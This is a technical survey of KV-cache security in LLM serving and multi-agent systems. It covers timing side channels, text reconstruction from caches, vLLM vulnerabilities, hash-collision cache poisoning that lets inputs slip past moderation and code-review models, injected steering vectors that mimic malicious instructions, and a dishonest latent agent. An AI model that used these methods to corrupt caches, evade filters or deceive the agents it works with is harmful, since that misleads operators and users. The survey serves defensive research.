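Many assistants search a document collection and add the passages they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The text before those passages, such as a user's chat history, usually differs between users, so ordinary prefix caching can't reuse the passages' cached states across users.

This difference also hides the timing signal. In *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the signal for a 300-token document. A correct guess saved 17.68 milliseconds when the text before the document also matched. When that text didn't match, the timing difference was 0.06 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from noise.

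Position-independent reuse restores the time saving, which also restores the leak. The serving program loads stored passages in fixed-size chunks and recomputes the tokens left over at the edges. The time this takes depends on the number of leftover tokens, which depends on the length of the private text before the passage. Sun, Liu and colleagues found that they could infer this length to the exact token and then recover the text.

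The tests used vLLM together with LMCache, a program that stores and reuses caches. The attack recovered up to 100% of its targets when there were few possible texts, and needed as few as 63 requests per token. These are best-case results, so they give little indication of how well the attack works on long, unpredictable prompts.

The same team proposes padding text to standard lengths and making the recomputation take the same time whatever the text contains. They report that this almost eliminated the timing difference with negligible loss of throughput, while still letting users share caches.

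### Reconstructing text from the cache itself

Timing attacks can only test guesses, but a stored cache has a separate entry for every token. Luo and colleagues tested how much text someone could recover with both the cache and the model's weights, using 1,000 samples from real chats and seven open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each reconstruction for similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated text scores below 0.1.

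*Inversion* runs the model's calculation backwards. If the matrix $W_v$ that turns a token's input vector $x$ into its value $v$ has an inverse, then

$$x = v\,(W_v^{\top})^{-1}$$

In the first layer, $x$ identifies the token. Inversion recovered the input to LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, almost perfectly from that layer. It failed in deeper layers, where each vector mixes information from several tokens. It also failed on most newer models, whose matrices shrink the vector and therefore have no inverse. For example, Qwen3-4B turns 2,560 numbers into 1,024 when it computes the values.

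*Collision* avoids this obstacle by running the model forwards. The attacker uses a copy of the model to compute cache entries for candidate tokens, then picks the token whose entry most closely matches the stolen one. When the attacker had the exact weights and knew how closely true and false candidates usually match, the scores were at least 0.98 for all five models tested this way, and a single layer of the cache was enough.

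The attacker needs a model closely related to the target. When the attacker used a public base model against a fine-tuned version of it, the attack scored 0.89 for the first layer but only 0.26 for a middle one. With LLaMA-7B against Llama 2 7B, the attack did no better than chance.

In *injection*, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model and asks it to repeat what came before. The average score was 0.58, which indicates that the model often conveyed the gist without the exact words.

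For a service that runs a public model, a cache is therefore about as sensitive as the prompt it came from. Deleting the prompt but keeping the cache would give users little privacy.

### Scrambling stored caches

Luo and colleagues also built a defence called KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache before it leaves protected memory. For a block of keys $K$, with one row per token, it stores

$$K' = S\,P\,(K + A)\,M$$

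Here $A$ is a secret mask, $P$ puts the rows in a new random order for every block, and $S$ and $M$ are secret matrices that mix the rows and columns. The scheme transforms values the same way. A server that knows the secrets can reverse the mixing and remove the mask. It doesn't need to restore the order of the rows, because each key encodes its token's position and attention computes a sum that doesn't depend on the order. The team built $M$ into the model's weights in advance to reduce computation while the model runs.

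KV-Cloak reduced the reconstruction scores to the level of random text. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed at 66.8%. Adding random noise to the cache instead of using KV-Cloak cut accuracy to 28.3%, and the same amount of noise barely hindered the stronger collision attack on a smaller model.

The scrambling took 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache. AES, a standard encryption method, took 3,021 milliseconds, almost as long as the 3,439 needed to compute the cache from the text. However, the team had not optimised the software used in these tests for speed. A faster version of AES could narrow the gap considerably, so the result is weak evidence that encryption is impractical.

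AES may also be more secure. Luo and colleagues estimate that finding KV-Cloak's secrets would take $(b^2d + bd^2)\,b!$ steps, where $b$ is the number of tokens in a block and $d$ is the length of a key. That is about $2^{62}$ steps for blocks of 16 tokens and keys of length 128, while trying every 128-bit AES key would take $2^{128}$. Blocks of 32 tokens would raise KV-Cloak's figure to about $2^{137}$, but the accuracy tests used blocks of 16.

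### Limiting what another agent can recover

Encryption and scrambling protect a cache from people who transmit or store it. The intended receiver can still recover everything in it, which is a problem in a latent handoff if the sender has seen private information that the receiver shouldn't have.

Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, train a small network to alter each cache before an agent sends it. During training, a second network tries to recover the private input from the altered cache. The first network learns to minimise

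$$L_{\text{task}} - \beta L_{\text{rec}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the agents' error on their task and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the second network's error in recovering the private input. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to privacy.

The team tested a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of tasks that involve private information. A language model judged whether each recovered text meant the same as the original.

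| Protection | Private inputs recovered | Task accuracy | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 72.0% | 0.78 |
| Training agents to keep secrets out of their written output | 84.5% | 70.0% | 0.61 |
| Random noise | 33.2% | 42.0% | 0.29 |
| LCGuard | 21.6% | 71.0% | 0.71 |

The second row shows why checking only what agents write is not enough, since their caches still contained the private information.

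In a separate test, strengthening the protection by raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 2 cut recovery from 32% to 19.5%, but it also cut accuracy from 73% to 61%. LCGuard had a small effect on speed. Agents that shared unprotected caches worked 4.1 times as fast as agents that exchanged text, and with LCGuard they worked 3.6 times as fast.

LCGuard offers no guarantee against a better attacker. Using a larger network for the recovery attempts raised their success rate from 28.5% to 36.5%. Some of the reported numbers also need checking, because for LLaMA-3.1-8B each method has exactly the same recovery rate and helpfulness on two different benchmarks, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

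The method changes the cache, so the altered cache no longer matches the one the receiver would compute from the sender's text. A verification check that compares the two would reject honest senders.

### Protection and cost

The simplest way to protect customers from one another is to give each a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different customers rarely send the same long text. Relays are an exception, since many of their customers use the same coding tools, which begin every request with long public instructions. Sun, Cai and colleagues therefore suggest sharing the cache for the public instructions and separating customers only for the text that follows. In their simulation, this raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5%.

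Sharing only some cache entries is meant to preserve more of the computational savings. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) presents SafeKV, which classifies cache entries as safe or sensitive and shares only the safe ones. Software can easily recognise an email address or phone number, but a trade secret written in ordinary words is much harder to detect, and classifying it as safe even once exposes it.

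A provider could also delay answers that use the cache so that they take as long as others. Gu and colleagues point out that customers would then lose the faster responses, while the provider would still save computing time. The provider would also have to hide the cached token counts and discounts, since they too reveal when the cache was used.

| Defence | Whom it protects against | What remains exposed | Reported cost |
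|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per tenant | Other tenants | Text shared among a tenant's own users, or among a relay's customers | Lost reuse between tenants |
| Secret salt or customer label | Anyone with a different salt or label | Routes where a program drops or overwrites it | 1.7 to 2.5% in a simulation that kept public text shared |
| Selective sharing | Other tenants | Secrets wrongly sorted as safe | Lost reuse of sensitive entries |
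| KV-Cloak | People who store or carry caches | Timing and token counts | 15 ms per gigabyte |
| AES encryption | People who store or carry caches | Timing and token counts | 3,021 ms per gigabyte in unoptimised software |
| LCGuard | Receiving agents and others who see the cache | About a fifth of private inputs in the main test | 1 point of accuracy and some speed |

A cloud service that stores caches on machines it doesn't fully trust needs at least two of these defences, because salts don't stop an intruder from reading the stored numbers, and encrypted caches still produce faster answers, which can reveal that another user sent the same text.

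## 2025 to 2026: Software flaws in accepting tensors and looking up caches

Salts and encryption protect what users have written, but a service that loads internal states also has to protect itself. Regardless of what a state contains, a malicious file carrying it can compromise the computer that opens the file, or the service can look up a stored state and get one that belongs to different text. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported flaws of both kinds in vLLM and similar programs.

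### Why a table of numbers can be dangerous

Serving programs handle embeddings and caches as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a stated shape. To save or send a tensor, a program packs it into bytes, and the program that loads it unpacks them. An attacker who controls the bytes can try to exploit flaws in the unpacking code.

One risk comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions for rebuilding an object, which the receiver's computer follows when loading the file, so opening a stranger's pickle file can mean running the stranger's code. PyTorch, the library underneath vLLM, has a restricted loading mode meant to prevent this, but Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050122* (2026) lists a flaw that let a crafted file run code even in that mode.

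Files that contain only data can also be unsafe to load. If most of the numbers in a tensor are zero, a program can save space by storing it as a sparse tensor, which records only the nonzero values, their positions and the overall shape. To use it, the receiver reserves memory for the full shape and writes each value at its position. If a position lies outside the shape, the value can overwrite memory that the program uses for something else. This may crash the program and, in some cases, let an attacker run code.

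The fix is to check that every position falls within the tensor's shape before writing anything. PyTorch skips this check by default to save time, so each program that accepts sparse tensors from outsiders has to turn it on.

Servers also need to check a tensor's stated shape. vLLM's security guide warns that an upload of a few hundred bytes can expand into hundreds of gigabytes, so a limit on upload size can't prevent the server from running out of memory.

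### Four flaws in vLLM

The first flaw was in how vLLM transferred caches between machines. vLLM has a setting for the network address at which a machine receives caches. One transfer method did not apply this setting and accepted connections from every network the machine was on, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025). It also unpacked incoming data with pickle, so anyone who could connect could run commands on the server. Three parties independently reported the flaw, which is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-47277.

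The risk was limited to servers that used vLLM's older engine with that transfer method, were also connected to a less trusted network, and relied on the ignored setting for protection. Red Hat, which sells products that include vLLM, describes cache transfer in the older engine as experimental and advises against using it in production.

These conditions explain why the severity scores differ. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) lists 9.8 out of 10, which assumes that an attacker can connect from anywhere with little effort. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* gives 7.5, which assumes that the attack is hard to carry out and requires access to a neighbouring network. The fix limits connections to the private network address, according to Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service*. Fewer machines can then connect, but operators are still expected to trust those that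 can.

The second flaw was in a feature meant for users. vLLM accepted sparse tensors as prompt embeddings without checking the positions in them. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a November 2025 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that a malformed tensor could crash the server and might let the sender run code on it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 and treats it as more serious than the first because it was in a standard interface that users could reach over a network.

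vLLM's first fix didn't add the missing check. It switched embedding inputs off by default, and a follow-up advisory in January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), described this as "not sufficient". Operators who switched the feature on were still exposed until version 0.13.0, which checked the positions.

CVE-2026-56340, a separate catalogue entry added in June 2026, covers the period between the two fixes. Assessors disagree about what an attacker could have done. VulnCheck, the security company that registered the flaw, gave it a severity score of 8.7 in its advisory *vLLM* and listed possible theft and alteration of data. NVD's analysts listed only loss of service.

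In some later versions, vLLM switched the check on while it unpacked a tensor and then restored the previous setting. The setting applied to the whole program, so tensors unpacked at the same time could interfere with one another, and a malformed one could get through. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 6.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) calls it an incomplete repair of the flaw from November 2025. Repairing the check took three rounds of fixes over about nine months.

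| Flaw | Made public | Affected versions | When a server was exposed | Severity (out of 10) | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-47277 | May 2025 | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | Older engine, one cache transfer method, reachable network | 9.8 (Red Hat: 7.5) | Connections limited to the private address |
| CVE-2025-62164 | November 2025 | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | Users could send embeddings | 8.8 | Embedding inputs off by default |
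| CVE-2026-56340 | June 2026 | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 | Embedding inputs switched on | 8.7 | Positions checked |
| CVE-2026-73557 | August 2026 | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 | Embedding inputs switched on | 6.3 | Gap in the check closed |

(The last two scores use a newer version of the scoring system, so small differences between rows mean little.)

Other serving programs have had similar problems when they split prefill and decoding between machines. LightLLM, up to version 1.1.0, passed incoming data straight to pickle without checking who had sent it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail*. LMDeploy checked a message's type only after unpacking it, when any code inside would already have run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* gives that flaw a score of 9.3 and lists the affected versions as 0.9.2 to before 0.16.0. These messages were only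 requests to free cache memory, so routine messages about a cache can be as dangerous as the cache itself.

### What vLLM expects operators to keep private

vLLM's 2026 security guide leaves much of the protection to the operator. The traffic between machines, which the guide wants on an isolated network, is insecure by default partly because vLLM relies on PyTorch's communication software. That software sends messages unencrypted, accepts connections from anywhere and leaves out authorisation for the sake of speed. The guide adds that isolation isn't a form of encryption, so operators who must encrypt this traffic need other software to do it.

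The guide also assumes that vLLM's cache directories are private. vLLM loads files from them without cryptographic integrity checks, so it can't detect altered files, and some of the file formats can run code. Most of these directories hold compiled programs and downloaded files, not KV caches. Even so, an operator who puts them on shared storage trusts everyone who can write to that storage with the whole server. The guide advises restricting write access and never copying cache files from untrusted sources.

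Requiring an access key doesn't solve the problem, because the key protects only part of vLLM's interface. Some of the unprotected functions can pause the server or change the model's weights. The guide therefore tells operators to put a gateway in front of vLLM that lets through only the kinds of request they allow.

For embeddings, vLLM's current guide lists a default limit of 2 GiB (about 2.1 gigabytes) on the memory each upload can take up once unpacked. vLLM checks the upload's stated shape against this limit before reserving any memory. The guide for version 0.26.0 didn't yet list the limit. At two bytes per number, 2 GiB holds the embeddings of about 419,000 Qwen3-4B tokens, roughly ten times as many as the model's configuration allows.

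Red Hat says the guide's philosophy emphasises performance and makes administrators responsible for a secure environment. This is reasonable for a company that runs all the machines on a closed network. It is harder to apply when customers send their own embeddings or another organisation computes the cache, because the system then works only if the untrusted party can get through the isolation.

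### How a lookup can return the wrong state

The second danger is that a service searches its own cache and retrieves a state that its model computed correctly, but from different text. This can happen without a malformed file.

vLLM finds stored states by the hash of each block of tokens, which serves as the block's cache key. vLLM's *Prefix caching* lists what goes into it:

$$k_i = H(k_{i-1}, t_i, e_i)$$

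Here $k_i$ is the key of block $i$, $H$ is the hash function, $t_i$ is the block's tokens, and $e_i$ is extra information such as an image's fingerprint or a tenant's salt. Suppose a company's instructions fill four blocks. If someone changes a word in the second block, the keys of the last three blocks change, because each key depends on the one before it.

The key has a fixed length, and there are far more possible texts than keys, so some texts must share a key, which is called a collision. Suppose texts A and B have the same key, and A's state is in the cache. When a request with B arrives, the service finds the key and loads A's state. The model then answers as if it had processed A, although the request and the logs contain B and any text filter checks B.

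A cryptographic hash function makes it practically impossible to find any two inputs with the same key. With SHA-256, a standard one, an attacker would need about $2^{128}$ attempts. vLLM originally used Python's built-in hash function, which is faster but lacks this protection. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, a change in Python 3.12 made that function's results more predictable and collisions easier to exploit.

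OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) lists this flaw with a severity of only 2.6. Severity scores mainly reflect whether an attacker can steal or alter data or stop a service, and this one is based on a difficult attack with a small effect on data. The scores aren't designed to measure the harm of a wrong answer, which depends on what the model is used for.

### What the 2026 study found

In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined ten programs that cache work for language models. Seven run models and store internal states. In five of these seven (vLLM, AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm and Hugging Face's TGI), an attacker could produce collisions in the prefix cache. SGLang avoided the problem for text because it compares the tokens themselves, but its image cache, like vLLM's, was vulnerable. The other three programs work with semantic caches, which store finished answers instead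 of internal states and reuse them for similar questions. Wu, Wang and colleagues also poisoned semantic caches in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*.

The study reduces safe caching to four rules. A program turns an input into bytes, hashes the bytes into a key, and later uses the key to find a stored result. It can mistake one input for another at each of these steps.

| Design rule | What went wrong without it |
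|---|---|
| Two inputs may produce the same bytes only if they mean the same | vLLM fingerprinted images without some of the information that determines how they look |
| Different tenants must have different keys | One customer's entries can affect another's answers |
| Different bytes must produce different keys, except with negligible probability | Several programs used fast hash functions that don't resist deliberate collisions |
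| A lookup may return a result only if the match satisfies the other rules | Semantic caches returned answers to questions that were merely similar |

The team gives another example under the first rule. Some tokenizers replace every unfamiliar character with the same "unknown" token, so two different strings can produce identical token sequences. The cached state is correct, because the model would receive the same tokens in native inference. The mismatch is between the model's input and that of a text filter, which reads the original characters.

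Wu, Ying and colleagues assumed an attacker with an ordinary user's access, who can send requests and read the replies. They tested the attacks on their own machines, using vLLM 0.6.4 and open models with 7 billion parameters.

One test imitated a cat lovers' club that uses a model to reject pictures of dogs. The model recognised the dog in a picture sent on its own. The team then cleared the cache and sent a different-looking image with the same cache key, and the model found no dog in it. When the team sent the dog picture again, the server loaded the stored result for the other image and the model reported no dog, so the club would have published the picture.

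A similar test used a model that reviews program code. The model warned about a file that replaced a trusted software package with a malicious one. After the team submitted a harmless file with the same key, the warning disappeared, and the team confirmed from the server's log that the server had used the harmless file's state. In a variant that needed only one submission, the server loaded the state of an earlier, harmless block in place of the malicious block's state, so the model never processed the malicious code.

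The attacker in these tests supplies both colliding inputs and doesn't need to share a cache with a victim, so giving each tenant a separate cache would not have stopped the image attack.

Attacks on other users are harder. In one, the attacker replaces the cached state of an operator's standing instructions, which changes the answers of everyone who shares the cache. The attacker must know the exact instructions, and on a busy service frequent requests usually keep the genuine state in the cache. The team demonstrated this attack on a small open model, not Grok, using the structure of the published instructions for xAI's Grok.

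Finding a collision took about half an hour on two ordinary processor cores and cost roughly $0.05. The study reports a 100% hit rate for prefix collisions, meaning the lookup reliably returned the wrong state. It illustrates the effects on the model with individual examples and does not measure how often the model behaved as the attacker wanted. The study leaves open whether closed services such as OpenAI's and Google's are vulnerable, because outsiders don't know how those companies compute their keys.

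### Repairs and a recurrence

The repairs add little overhead. Adding a secret random value to the hash stops attackers from working out collisions in advance, and Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that it would raise the cost of an attack to about $88 million. Switching to SHA-256 slows down only the hashing. Processing a 50,000-token prompt can take seconds, while in a test posted on vLLM's forum, *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, hashing that many tokens took 3.64 milliseconds with SHA-256 and 0.83 with the old function.

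vLLM adopted the stronger protection gradually. Version 0.7.2 fixed the predictable keys, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025). vLLM added SHA-256 as an option in version 0.8.3 and made it the default in 0.11. For images, vLLM now converts every picture to a common format and includes its dimensions in the fingerprint, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM adopted the same method.

Six of the projects the team contacted confirmed the flaws. By the time the paper appeared, vLLM, AIBrix and GPTCache (a semantic cache) had fixed theirs, while SGLang, LMDeploy and rtp-llm had only acknowledged theirs.

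Operators who choose xxHash for speed would still lose the resistance to deliberate collisions that SHA-256 provides. vLLM's current guide lists xxHash among the available hash functions for the prefix cache, and the study found it unsafe in other programs.

A related flaw then appeared in LMCache, the cache storage program used in the document timing attacks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) reports that LMCache shortened image fingerprints to 16 bits, which leaves only 65,536 possible values. If the values are evenly spread, a set of about 300 pictures has an even chance of containing two with the same fingerprint. A proposed fix was still awaiting approval in July 2026, and in October OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) listed versions up to 0.5.4 as affected.

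OSV rates this flaw's severity at just 1.1, partly because a deliberate attack requires local access to the machine. The score doesn't cover accidents, but there are so few possible values that users could get answers about the wrong picture even without an attack.

### Are these just ordinary bugs?

A developer could reply that these flaws aren't specific to language models. Programmers have dealt with unsafe unpacking, missing bounds checks and weak hash functions for decades, and the known remedies work here too. Several of the flaws affected only unusual configurations. The collision fix adds only a few milliseconds to processing a long prompt, so operators can have security and still benefit from caching.

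This is largely right about the individual flaws, and it is a good reason to install updates before worrying about more exotic attacks. But similar flaws may keep appearing. Developers skipped the bounds check in PyTorch, chose the fast hash function in vLLM and left authorisation out of the communication software, all for speed. Speed is also the main reason for loading states, so developers will continue to be tempted to trade security for it. The repeated repairs to the embedding check and the short fingerprints in LMCache suggest that they don't always apply lessons from one component to the next.

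Like NVIDIA's format checks, these fixes (a bounds check and a size limit) would let well-formed adversarial embeddings through if the operator had enabled embedding inputs.

A better hash function has a similar limit, because vLLM computes the cache key from the tokens and other inputs, not from the stored keys and values. If someone alters the stored keys and values, the cache key stays the same, and a correct lookup returns the altered state. Detecting the change would require a check on the keys and values themselves, such as a signature that also covers the text they came from.

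## October 2025 to June 2026: Tampered caches and dishonest senders

In late 2025, researchers published systems that use latent handoffs, in which one agent passes its KV cache to another instead of a written message. They reported better and faster results than with text. Other researchers soon tested what happens when someone alters the cache or the sending agent is dishonest.

### Why agents exchange caches

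*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for avoiding written messages: they lose some of the information in the sender's internal state, they can be ambiguous, and they are slow to produce because the sender generates one token at a time.

Fu and colleagues first tested whether a cache can hold useful information beyond the text it represents. They had a model process worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the cache entries for the examples. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never processed the examples. The remaining entries represented the same question in both cases, so they must have contained information from the examples. Zhou and colleagues' models kept using hidden facts for the same reason.

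The system that Fu and colleagues built connects two different models. Both process the question, and a small trained network, which is a kind of mapper, combines their caches. For each layer $n$, the receiver then uses

$$C'_n = C_n + F_n(C_n, D_n)$$

where $C_n$ is the receiver's own cache, $D_n$ is the sender's cache from a matching layer, and $F_n$ is the trained network. A learned switch for each layer decides whether to add anything. The two models themselves stay unchanged.

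Exchanging caches raised average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points compared with having the sender write out an analysis, in tests with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three different senders. It was also 2.5 times as fast on average. In one test, exchanging text took 1,596 milliseconds, most of which the sender spent writing, while exchanging caches took 445. Qwen3-0.6B is very small, and larger receivers gained less.

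Fu and colleagues suggest that exchanging caches could also improve privacy, because no readable text passes between the models. This is doubtful, since Luo and colleagues could reconstruct text from a cache when they had a copy of the model that produced it.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, which needs no extra training because every agent runs the same model. An agent reasons by feeding its last hidden state, slightly adjusted, back in as the next input, rather than by writing text. It can repeat this dozens of times, and the researchers call the resulting states latent thoughts. The agent then passes its whole cache, including the entries for its prompt and its latent thoughts, to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. In a chain of four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver), only the solver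 writes text.

LatentMAS's headline gain of 14.6% is over a single model working alone. Over teams that exchanged text, the average gain was 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for a group of specialists reporting to a summariser. Both arrangements were at least four times as fast as their text versions. Some results were worse than with text. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 88.2% with caches and 89.8% with text on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

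Latent thoughts are harder to check because they don't correspond to any written tokens. Zou and colleagues built a debugging mode that converts them into readable text, but the next agent works from the original vectors, so a filter applied to the converted text would not check the agent's actual input.

### How much of the gain comes from the message

A higher score doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender had worked out. In August 2026, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong question. They measured

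$$\tau = A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{other}}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is the receiver's accuracy with the cache for its own question and $A_{\text{other}}$ is its accuracy with the cache for another question. Both caches are equally well formed, so the difference shows how much the specific content is worth.

On ordinary benchmarks, using the right cache instead of one from another question made very little difference. LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% on GSM8K with either cache. In all seven combinations of Qwen3 models and benchmarks tested, the researchers could rule out a difference larger than 2.8 points, the gain that LatentMAS had reported over text in a chain of agents. The right cache had a clear advantage in only one combination, by 1.5 points. On a set of medical exam questions, the receiver needed a normal-looking cache, but it hardly mattered which one. Replacing the cache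 with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4.

The results were very different when the sender had information that the receiver lacked. Cheng and colleagues made up random pairs of words, showed them only to the sender, and asked the receiver multiple-choice questions about them. Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the right cache. With a cache that held irrelevant pairs, it got 23 to 25% right, about the same as guessing. With a cache from another question, it gave the answer implied by that cache in about 64% of cases.

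The released version of Cache-to-Cache failed this test. Its receiver got about 23% right with the correct cache and 21 to 25% with the wrong one, so the researchers detected no transfer of the private facts. They tested only one configuration and don't conclude that Cache-to-Cache's benchmark gains are false.

These results suggest that exchanging caches is most useful when the sender has information that the receiver can't derive alone. That is also when the receiver is least able to detect a false or corrupted message.

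### The first altered caches

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, studied an attacker who can change stored keys but not the prompt or the model's weights. They call the attack Malicious Token Injection, although it adds no tokens. Attention compares a query $q$ with each stored key $k$, so adding a disturbance $\delta$ to a key changes the score to

$$\frac{q \cdot (k + \delta)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

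where $d$ is the length of the key. The last term makes the model give some tokens too much weight and others too little, even though their stored values haven't changed.

The damage depended on the task. On SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage, the strongest random noise cut the score for overlap with the correct answer from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the same noise cut accuracy from 91% to 69.5%. The weakest noise in this comparison cut the SQuAD score to 65.4 and the film review accuracy to 88%.

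The paper's abstract also says that corrupted caches destabilise agents' actions, but the paper's agent tests found no change. One type of agent completed 33.3% of its tasks with or without the attack. Another completed none even before the attack, so its score could not fall. The tests of possible defences are also uninformative, because the attacks they used did not reduce accuracy even without a defence. The study is therefore good evidence that strong noise can ruin answers, but it provides little evidence about agents or how to protect them.

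In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) tested an attack they call History Swapping. Unlike noise, which makes a cache less coherent, the attack replaces part of the cache with a coherent passage on another subject. They asked four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to explain how to make espresso. Partway through the answer, they overwrote recent cache entries with entries from an explanation of the life cycle of stars.

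The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations. In all 64, the researchers had replaced the entries in every layer. Replacing the entries in only a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The experiment's design implies that about 108 configurations covered every layer, so the success rate among those was probably close to 60%.

Some answers switched to stars immediately, and some later returned to coffee. Others stayed on coffee for hundreds of tokens before switching, or broke down into repetition. In one case, Qwen3-8B wrote at length about nebulae and black holes but ended with a summary table about espresso. A reader would notice these changes, but a filter that checked only the prompt would miss them. The study used one pair of topics and one family of models, so the success rate may not hold for other topics or models.

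Much smaller changes can be harder to notice. A hardware fault can flip a bit in memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) explains that, with prefix caching, vLLM keeps one physical copy of a shared prefix in the GPU's memory, and every request with that prefix reads it without checking whether it has changed. A single flip can therefore affect all of those requests without changing the answers to any others.

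Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, simulated such faults in vLLM running Qwen3-8B. Each fault changed one number in a shared block, either by reversing its sign or flipping the largest bit of its fractional part, which would turn 1.0 into 1.5. They had already found that a single flip altered many later answers without making them look damaged. In this paper, they measured how many of the altered answers were wrong.

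On programming tasks, only about 2% of the changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, about 60% did. Programming tasks often have several correct solutions, which may explain the difference. The wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes, so Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the stored blocks instead of relying on output monitoring.

### A text attack without the text

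The attacks described so far used noise, unrelated text or random faults. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (May 2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues tested whether someone could reproduce the effect of malicious instructions without including them in the input.

They ran LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B on the same questions, with and without malicious instructions, and recorded how the instructions changed the internal states. They turned these changes into steering vectors, using only the questions that the agents answered correctly without the instructions and incorrectly with them. They then added the vectors to the internal states in runs without malicious instructions. The attacker could alter an agent's hidden states or the cache it passed on, but not the prompts, the weights or the last agent in the chain.

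On GSM8K, the original instructions had cut accuracy from 87% to between 21 and 35%. The effect of the vectors depended on how the researchers made them and where they added them:

| How the researchers made the vector | Accuracy after changing an agent's hidden states | Accuracy after changing a cache passed between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | 90–92% | 37–89% |
| Main direction of change | 69–87% | 43–50% |
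| Vector trained to favour wrong answers | 20–29% | 3–20% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the caches passed between agents are more vulnerable than the agents' hidden states. The second row supports this most clearly. The trained vectors did serious damage in both caches and hidden states, and the pattern sometimes reversed on a programming benchmark. For example, changing the refiner's hidden states cut the score from 60.4% to 3.1%, while changing the cache it passed on cut it to 46.3%.

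For each entry in the table, the researchers tried many layers and strengths and reported only the most damaging combination that still produced valid output. When they changed both keys and values using the main direction of change, accuracy averaged 74% across all the valid combinations they tried, compared with 43.4% under the strongest attack.

To test whether any large enough disturbance would confuse the model, the researchers repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same strength in the same places. When they altered both keys and values, average accuracy was 72 to 90% with the random vectors and 43 to 50% with the attack vectors. Vectors made from ordinary variation between clean runs also did much less harm than the attack vectors. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

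Most of the answers were still well formed. In one maths problem about a calorie limit, the clean system allowed fractions of a serving and answered 48 grams. Under both the text attack and the vector attack, it assumed only whole servings were possible and answered 0. The assumption looks like an ordinary reasoning error, and nothing in the prompt would explain it.

The vectors also worked on GSM8K problems that the researchers had not used to make them, where altering the caches caused 92% of the original loss in accuracy.

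A simple detector caught many of these attacks. It learned how large the numbers in each layer usually are in clean runs, then flagged unusual patterns. For caches altered along the main direction of change, it detected 85% of the weakest attacks and 94% of those at twice the strength, with false alarms on about 4% of clean runs. It usually missed changes to hidden states unless they were very strong. However, the attacks were not designed to avoid the detector.

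### One dishonest specialist

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, June 2026) tested both a dishonest agent and an attacker who tries to avoid detection. In the system it studied, a planner reads the question and records what evidence the team needs. Several specialists then each examine a different part of the evidence. Each specialist sends a coordinator its full cache, including a few latent thoughts, and a short written statement of its findings. A verifier can read the statements and reject specialists it doesn't trust. The coordinator gives the final answer.

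The main test used Qwen3-4B and 65 puzzles adapted from HiddenBench, a benchmark in which no participant has all the necessary facts. The coordinator's answer exactly matched the correct one on 22 puzzles (0.338) when it received caches and on 15 (0.231) when it received only the written statements. This difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.14$). The advantage was much clearer on 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one document. The coordinator scored 0.450 on these with caches and 0.244 without them. Caches also shortened the estimated response time, but the specialists had to send an average of 279 megabytes per puzzle.

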